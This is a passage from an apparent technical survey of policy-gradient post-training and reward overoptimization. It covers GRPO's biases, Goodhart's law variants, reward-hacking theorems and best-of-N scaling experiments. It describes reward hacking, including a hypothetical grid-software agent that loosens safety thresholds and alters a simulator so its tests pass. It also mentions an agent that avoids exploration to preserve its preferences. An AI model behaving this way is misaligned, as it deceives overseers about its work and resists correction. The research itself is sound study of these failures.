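Dividing by the standard deviation changes the function that training climbs. Davis and Recht worked out the new function for right-or-wrong scores, leaving aside clipping and the averaging over tokens. Suppose the group is so large that its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average update for a prompt is then

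∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) in p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so in this idealized case GRPO climbs the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts rather than the average of p.

Raising the success rate from 45 to 55 per cent adds 0.20 to this function, while raising it from 1 to 11 per cent, or from 89 to 99, adds 0.48. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on gains near 0 and 100 per cent. Plain REINFORCE instead optimizes the success rate p itself. Davis and Recht show that rejection sampling, which fine-tunes only on correct answers, optimizes something close to log p. Under log p, going from 1 to 2 per cent adds as much as going from 50 to 100.

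Hard prompts still get smaller updates than prompts of medium difficulty, despite the extra weight. For a policy with one parameter per prompt, as in the earlier example, the slope of p is p(1 − p), so under REINFORCE a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate gets an average update about 25 times as large as one with a 1 per cent success rate. In the idealized version of GRPO, the ratio is about 5.

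Small groups greatly weaken the effect, because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct answer. For groups of eight answers, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula multiplies the slope of p by 2.6 at a success rate of 1 per cent, compared with 10 in the idealized formula. The ratio between the two prompts is then about 18, much closer to REINFORCE's 25 than to the idealized formula's 5.

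*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) contains a simulation with groups of eight that also shows a modest shift. It trained 6,000 one-parameter policies, one per prompt, with starting success rates taken from a real mathematics dataset. Under GRPO, 17.0 per cent of the total gradient came from prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for a variant without the division. The prompts share no parameters, so progress on one cannot help or harm another, unlike in a language model.

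When prompts share parameters, the choice of function can determine which of them improve. Suppose one policy solves two problems 50 and 2 per cent of the time, and another solves them 43 and 8 per cent of the time. The second policy has a lower average success rate, 25.5 per cent against 26, but a higher total arcsine objective, 2.00 against 1.85. It also scores higher under Davis and Recht's formula for groups of eight. An algorithm that climbs this objective can therefore lower the average proxy score even when it optimizes the objective correctly.

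Whether that is a fault depends on what developers want from the model. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the success rate itself. They also point out that the choice of function does not change the final optimum if the model can reach 100 per cent success on every prompt, although it may affect how training gets there.

### Length and difficulty

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO that make its updates depart from the gradient of the average score. One comes from averaging over the tokens of each answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones.

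This affects how to interpret DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Many researchers took the growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspected that GRPO's formula was partly responsible, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that doesn't average over tokens or divide by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer with both algorithms as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Some of the extra length accompanied better performance, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

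*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives further evidence for the same mechanism. Fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct responses alone. The problem also extends beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

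The other bias is the difficulty weighting that produces the arcsine. Dr. GRPO removes it, so the average update at the start of a batch points along the gradient of the success rate. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it gives each question a weight of p(1 − p). That weight is part of the true gradient of the success rate, so it is a bias only by the standard that every question should count equally, whatever its difficulty.

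### Updates that climb no function at all

An update rule can also fail to be the gradient of any function. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved this for a rule common in robotics and game-playing, where agents act over many steps and researchers discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The correct gradient of the discounted total discounts the rewards that follow each action, and also discounts each action's contribution to the update by how late in the episode the action comes. The rule Nota and Thomas studied, which most software uses, leaves out the second discount.

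Nota and Thomas tested the resulting rule with a standard fact about smooth functions. If a list of slopes comes from one function, the first slope must change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second slope changes with the first parameter. They built a two-step task in which these rates differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so no function has those slopes for any γ below 1.

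They also found a task in which the rule leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two choices with a shared parameter, so it has the same probability of choosing action A each time. Choosing A both times earns 1, then −2, then 100. Choosing B both times earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ at 0, the rule compares only immediate rewards. A is better by 2 at the first choice and worse by 4 at the second, and since the rule weights both choices equally, it drives the policy toward B. The discounted objective counts only the first reward, which favours A. B is therefore the worst policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

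The result depends on γ being less than 1. Language-model training usually gives one score to a complete response and applies it to every token without discounting, so γ = 1. The omitted discount then equals 1, and the rule is the true policy gradient. Even with discounting, the rule may be useful as an approximation, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats it as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient. Nota and Thomas also note that their theorem does not rule out PPO's surrogate having a proper gradient while the batch stays fixed.

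The same symmetry test reveals a separate problem with GRPO's averaging over tokens. Without clipping or division by the standard deviation, and with the success rate p as the baseline, the average update is the gradient of the average of (score/length), minus p times the gradient of the average of (1/length). The second term generally fails the test because p changes with the parameters. With token averaging, GRPO's average update therefore need not be the gradient of any fixed function, and the arcsine describes only the version without it.

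### Surrogate and reward on control tasks

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how well PPO's surrogate objective tracked the reward. They trained simulated robots to walk and hop, using PPO and its predecessor TRPO. At several stages of training, they moved the parameters along the update direction and computed the surrogate and the average reward at each point.

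Early in training, the surrogate objective and the reward rose and fell together. Later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Larger samples mostly fixed this mismatch for TRPO, but PPO's step often lowered the reward even with several orders of magnitude more data, so sampling noise cannot fully explain the mismatch for PPO.

They also compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 actions, the usual number, with one from ten million. The agreement was poor and sometimes zero or negative, yet the robots kept improving. These networks learned to move from scratch and relied on value models, so the measurements do not apply directly to a pretrained language model. The length bias in GRPO is more direct evidence of such a gap between surrogate and reward in post-training. "True reward" in this work means the simulator's score, which is still a proxy for what the researchers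 wanted from the robot.

### Reward models that score answers alike

The spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy learns. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still score all the policy's likely responses between 0.500 and 0.501. The advantages would then be tiny, making the gradient tiny too.

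Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model's scores for the policy's own responses vary little. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, provided the inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response. This comparison assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response.

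Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies that ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of the policy's response pairs correctly. They then built a perfectly accurate proxy by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the gold reward and 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained proxies. Training on the squeezed proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one imperfect proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

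After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, and a measure combining variance with accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six proxies, and Razin and colleagues designed one of the six to be accurate and slow. The main runs also used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would cancel a uniform shrinking of the scores but also magnify noise among responses that are about equally good.

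Closely spaced scores are not a problem for best-of-N, because it uses only their ranking. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Accuracy also matters more the longer a policy-gradient run continues. When Razin and colleagues trained for long enough on an imperfect proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward itself, and in some runs it began to fall.

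## Why can stronger optimization of a proxy make results worse?

Training on an imperfect reward function can improve a model for a while and then undo the improvement, even though the function stays the same. This happens because the optimization pressure changes, meaning how strongly training selects for a high proxy score.

### Measuring pressure

Optimization strength is simplest to measure for best-of-N sampling, which keeps one output out of N. This choice amounts to log₂N bits of selection, so best-of-16 applies 4 bits, and each doubling of N adds one more.

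KL divergence measures the same selection by how much it changes the distribution of outputs. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. A random output then has a uniformly random rank. The best of N outputs ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its probability density at u is N × u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a random output. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. For the best output, log u averages −1/N, which gives

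KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Picking at random from the top sixteenth of outputs would move the policy 2.77 nats (four bits). Best-of-16 moves it less because its winner falls outside the top sixteenth about 36 per cent of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better output almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula fails here because the N samples repeat the same output. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the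 divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and outputs no likelier than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula works well for long texts.

Measuring optimization in bits suits a process that draws samples and ranks them, but gradient descent moves from point to point and ignores most of the space, so there is no list of candidates to count. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes this objection and adds that a long search is not evidence of strong optimization pressure, because the search may be inefficient. It suggests looking instead for proxy scores or inputs that are extreme compared with the rest of the space. KL divergence avoids the counting problem because it depends only on the starting and final policies.

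### The most a given pressure can gain

A limit on KL divergence is also a limit on how far the average reward can rise. The last section showed that the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of e^(R/β) over the starting policy's outputs. If those rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then log Z = σ²/(2β²). For a policy that has moved K nats, this gives

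average reward ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

The inequality holds for every positive β, so the tightest version uses the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is σ/√(2K), and the bound becomes

average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof along the same lines in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With 1.84 nats of KL divergence, no policy can gain more than 1.92σ. Best-of-16 gains 1.77σ, the expected maximum of 16 normal draws, which is 92 per cent of that limit. The KL-regularized optimum from the last section reaches the limit, because reweighting a normal distribution by an exponential shifts it without changing its shape.

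Doubling the gain from 2σ to 4σ raises the minimum KL divergence from 2 nats to 8. For best-of-N, this raises the minimum number of samples from 19 to about 8,100.

The derivation uses only the reward's distribution under the starting policy, so it also applies to the true value and to its negative. If the true value is normally distributed under the starting policy, best-of-16 cannot lower its average by more than 1.92 standard deviations either, however bad the proxy is. Low optimization pressure therefore limits the damage as well as the gain. The limit on damage is weaker if the starting policy's outputs include rare disasters that a normal distribution would not predict.

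### From a flawed proxy to a worse result

Stronger optimization of a proxy makes results worse only if the proxy overrates some outputs, the search finds those outputs, and the loss from choosing them is greater than what the search gains elsewhere.

A small example meets all of these conditions. Suppose the true values of ordinary outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score equals the true value for these outputs. One output in 10,000 exploits a loophole and has a true value of −5 but a proxy score of 6. Best-of-N almost always picks the loophole output when it is among the samples, because an ordinary output almost never scores above 6.

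| N | Bits | Chance of picking the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.2% | 1.76 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.0% | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63.2% | −1.74 |

The average true value rises, levels off and then drops below its starting level of zero. At 16 samples, the search almost never finds the loophole. At 10,000 samples it usually does, and the result is bad only because the loophole's true value is so low. If that value were 4, the proxy would still overrate the loophole by 2 points, but the average at 10,000 samples would be 3.95, slightly better than with no loophole.

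### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Many proxies score every output with some random error. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, where the true value and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a high score then comes from true value and half from error. An output with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one with a score of 10 has an expected true value of 5. The shortfall grows from 2 to 5, but the expected true value keeps rising with the score.

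Larger errors reduce the share of the score that reflects true value, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, that share is a tenth on average. A result that falls short of its score therefore does not show that optimization went too far. A team that picks the best of many candidates on a noisy benchmark should expect the winner to do worse on a fresh test, and may still have made the right choice.

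Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed because its chance of exceeding a large x falls roughly as 1/x³. If the error follows this distribution and the true value is standard normal, the average true value at each proxy score is as follows.

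| Proxy score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the true value peaks near a score of 3 and then falls back toward zero. A true value of 10 is so rare under a normal distribution (about one in 10²³) that a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error on an ordinary output.

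*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in general form. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the average true value back to where it started. If the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the same selection raises the average true value without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization yields no average improvement over the starting policy, though the output is no worse on average either.

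### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Heavy-tailed errors also make the KL penalty used in RLHF less effective. Kwa and colleagues proved that with such errors, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one in a billion of the starting policy's outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1 per cent of the time gains at least about 10 points of average proxy score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting policy. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that gain would require a divergence of 50 nats. If the true value is normally distributed,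 a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats can improve it by at most 0.024 standard deviations, according to the σ√(2K) bound.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A policy could then raise its average score by making rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

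The heavy-tailed result does not apply to bounded rewards, such as those from a checker that returns 0 or 1. But bounding a reward can also distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They then used an adversarial search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points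 while diverging from the chat model by about 13 nats. The results show no sign of the failure described in the theorem, though the models were small even by 2024 standards and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Even with light-tailed errors, stronger optimization can stop improving the true value if the errors depend on that value. In a counterexample, Kwa and colleagues let the true value be standard normal and add a normal error with a variance of 4 only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and none of its errors is heavy-tailed. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from outputs of ordinary quality, because only those have errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Either way, the true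 value stops growing however high the score goes. The errors of real reward models probably also depend on the true value. Length is one plausible source, if a model overrates long answers and the longest answers are padded.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. In the regressional type, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. The normal error and the independent heavy-tailed error are both examples. The true value falls short of the proxy, but on average it does not drop below its starting point.

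In the extremal variant, a proxy works in the ordinary range but fails outside it. The loophole in the best-of-N example is one case. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of a rocket whose designers keep cutting weight to save money. Lighter rockets are better up to a point, but beyond that point the structure has a weakness that no test has covered.

In the causal variant, the optimizer raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. The CoastRunners agent did this by scoring points without racing. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* illustrates the difference with someone filling a cup with water. The failure is extremal if they overfill the cup until it spills, and causal if they move it closer to a wall to catch more water and break it against the wall. Moving the cup takes little optimization pressure, so a small KL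 divergence protects less against causal failures than against extremal ones.

The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own aims, such as a web publisher who learns which features a search engine ranks highly and writes pages to match. Most post-training has no such opponent, although people who supply data or preference labels could become one.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

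*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the average proxy reward can lower the average true reward. The paper proves that if policies can vary freely, even within a small region, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank all the policies in that region exactly as the true reward does.

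The condition is so strict because policies can mix outputs in any proportion. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always produces B averages 1 on both measures. A policy that produces A 40 per cent of the time and C the rest averages a true value of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1.2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable.

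If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, apart from a degenerate case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this result as a corrected form of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. In the example, if the policy must always produce A, always B or always C, a proxy that gives 1 to A and 0 to the others is unhackable, though it ignores the difference between B and C.

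A hackable proxy may still be safe to maximize. Fully optimizing the 3, 1, 0 proxy leads to a policy that always produces A, which is also the best policy by the true value. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true value, even two that training would never compare. A language model with shared parameters cannot freely mix all possible texts, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The theorem still shows that ranking individual outputs correctly does not by itself guarantee that every increase in the average proxy score is an improvement. Whether the true value falls during training depends on the path the optimizer takes.

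### The geometry of a reversal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the path that steepest ascent takes on a proxy reward. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the average reward is a linear function on it. Steepest ascent moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

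A choice among three outputs shows how the true value can fall once one output's probability reaches zero. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy scores of 0.8, 1 and 0. A policy that starts with equal probabilities has an average true value of 0.53. Steepest ascent on the proxy raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C until C reaches zero, with A at 44 per cent and B at 56 per cent. The average true value is now 0.78. After that, the policy can raise its proxy score only by shifting probability from A to B, which lowers the true value. Training ends with the policy always choosing B, for a true value of 0.6.

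All of the early improvement came from avoiding C, which was bad under both rewards. The rewards differed on A and B, but this mattered only after the policy no longer chose C. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is less than 90 degrees, and the policy starts away from any face, the true reward must rise along the first straight stretch of the path. In the example, the angle is 34 degrees. Each later face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to start falling as optimization pressure increases.

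Their early-stopping rule uses the proxy's rate of increase, which is the gain in average proxy reward divided by the distance the policy has moved. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the next step's rate falls below

sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

after removing the part of the vector that makes no difference between policies. In the example, the vector has a length of 0.75 and the threshold is 0.42. The rate is 0.75 until C disappears and 0.14 afterwards, so the rule stops training at exactly the right point.

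If the true reward is within the allowed angle of the proxy, the rule guarantees that it has not fallen by the time training stops. But the rule is cautious, because it stops training as soon as any reward within that angle could fall. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right and the developers had still allowed for an error of 34 degrees, the rule would have stopped at 0.91, short of the maximum of 1.

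Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated tasks, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random processes with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The early-stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The proxies were random mixtures of two random rewards, so the 19.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail. The experiments do show that a flawed proxy often does no harm even when it is fully optimized.

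To use the rule on a language model, developers would need an upper limit on θ, the angle between what they want and what they measure. They could estimate this limit by having experts judge a sample of outputs. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy may accurately measure some things that people care about but leave out others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case by describing the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a minimum value. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, and the proxy depends on only some of the features.

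Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were above that value, the optimizer could reduce it and use the resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition on the true utility and the costs, called compactness, and concluded that proxy optimization would eventually become harmful.

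In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about omitted features but disputes the conclusion about harm. He considers two features, x and y, that cannot go below zero and are subject to a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss of about 1.75 for a world that started at x = 3, y = 3, but a gain of about 0.25 for one that started at x = 2, y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, but the theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted feature can fall far enough, and here it cannot go below zero.

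Neth also argues that compactness excludes reasonable cases, because compactness fails for any utility function with a lower bound. Things can surely get worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "minimal balance", every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, but may still improve on the present one. Under "actual balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any state in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing would. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Actual balance holds if any number of papers with no significance would be worse than the department's present output.

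The actual balance condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires the end point of the search to be worse than the start. People can still check it by listing what the proxy omits and asking whether they would accept losing any of it completely. The theorem also relies on a strict trade-off, in which the optimizer can always convert an omitted feature into proxy score. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, its explanations need not become unreadable unless clear writing lowers its accuracy or uses more tokens. And the result holds only in the limit, so it does not show how soon the harm begins.

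### When is the result a catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a major blackout. An incompetent agent would not have got its changes accepted. Developers can patch any loophole they know about, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in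 advance.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy needs:

bits about the true reward ≥ (1/a) × D(v, w)

Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities v and w, where v is the safety threshold and w is slightly above the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary reward. If the outcome that scores highest on the proxy is unattainable, the agent needs a safe alternative, and if that is also unattainable, it needs another. The factor 1/a reflects how many alternatives it needs.

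With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable only once in a billion environments, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but collecting it is not obviously infeasible. Marklund and colleagues get an infeasibly large figure by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, then multiplying by millions or billions.

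The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so from knowing that one blackout is bad, you learn nothing about a slightly different blackout. Real reward models generalize between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that grouping barely helps if a group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. Their argument seems too pessimistic for a group such as "the grid keeps running safely", which an operator can achieve in many ways and in almost every environment. If a were close to 1, the bound in the numerical example would shrink to a few bits.

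They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the policies that look equally good in advance are better than others, then with any information at all, some proxy, optimized with some limited level of pressure, does better than the best policy chosen without information. The theorem does not identify the right level of pressure.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, defines how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, using two reference points. The first is the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. An outcome can fall below this level without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the environment. The closer an agent brings the world to this second level,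 the more it has undone of what makes the present state good for people.

These results differ in severity when measured against these reference points. In the three-output example, the policy finishes below its peak but above its starting value. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, it returns to its starting value. Under Neth's actual balance, it ends below its starting value. Only Marklund and colleagues' result concerns an outcome that destroys most of what people value.

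### Does training reach the flaw?

Several of these theorems assume that the optimizer finds the highest-scoring policy. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that reinforcement learning does not work this way. Reward strengthens the computations that produced the behaviour the model tried, so an exploit that the model never tries is not reinforced, even if it would score highest.

In one example, Turner describes an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1, while a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent explores only by following its own policy, and that policy never enters the maze, its expected update toward the blueberry is zero. He adds that an agent able to foresee how training would change it might deliberately avoid the maze to keep its present preferences.

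By this argument, we can't conclude that training will produce a policy just because that policy would score highest. Mei and colleagues saw the same effect even with exact gradients, in runs where learning was slow when the best action started out improbable. By contrast, training could find the exploit in CoastRunners because an agent moving at random will sometimes hit a target twice.

How much protection this offers depends on how rare the exploit is. A run with 2,048 responses per batch produces about a million responses in 500 batches. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, the run has about a 64 per cent chance of producing it at least once. If the chance per response is one in a trillion, the chance for the whole run is about one in a million. Once an exploit turns up, it can spread quickly, because GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage.

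The model may also reach a rare exploit in stages. It might almost never produce the complete exploit at first, but if a partial version scores slightly better than an honest answer, training makes that version common, and small variations on it then become likely. Training that favours related behaviours can also make the exploit more likely, because the behaviours share parameters. In the maze, an agent whose choices depend on predicted reward may go for the blueberry without ever having tasted one, if it can predict the blueberry's reward.

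Turner also argued against the separate claim that training produces models whose goal is reward. Overoptimization doesn't require such a goal. If a model sometimes pads its answers and the reward model scores those answers higher, training will make it produce more of them, even if the model has never represented its reward and pursues no goal.

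## What have experiments on overoptimization found?

Researchers can prove that a flawed proxy may fail under optimization pressure, but they need experiments to find where a particular reward model fails. They need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs at many levels of pressure, and human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

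### A gold model in place of people

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-N, and recorded the gold score during optimization. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

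As pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)  
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of d, and β is the rate at which the proxy's flaws eat into it. (The square root is a natural choice, because the largest possible gain from the last section, σ√(2K), is also proportional to d.)

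For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For RL, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-N then does best at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. If a better proxy halves β, the peak gain doubles to 2.5 standard deviations, but reaching it takes 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. That is far too many to draw in practice, so a moderate improvement in the proxy can be enough to keep best-of-N from overoptimizing.

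Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples (10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the RL formula is weaker. That formula can't hold near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

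The averages cover many prompts, including one that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the response with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

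The gold model is also wrong about some answers. The experiment measures how far the proxy reward model departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The two models also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that don't show up in either score.

The fall in gold score means that the proxy can't simply be the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If it were, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, as the last section showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, in which the policy produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not test the causes separately.

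### Reward-model size, data and policy size

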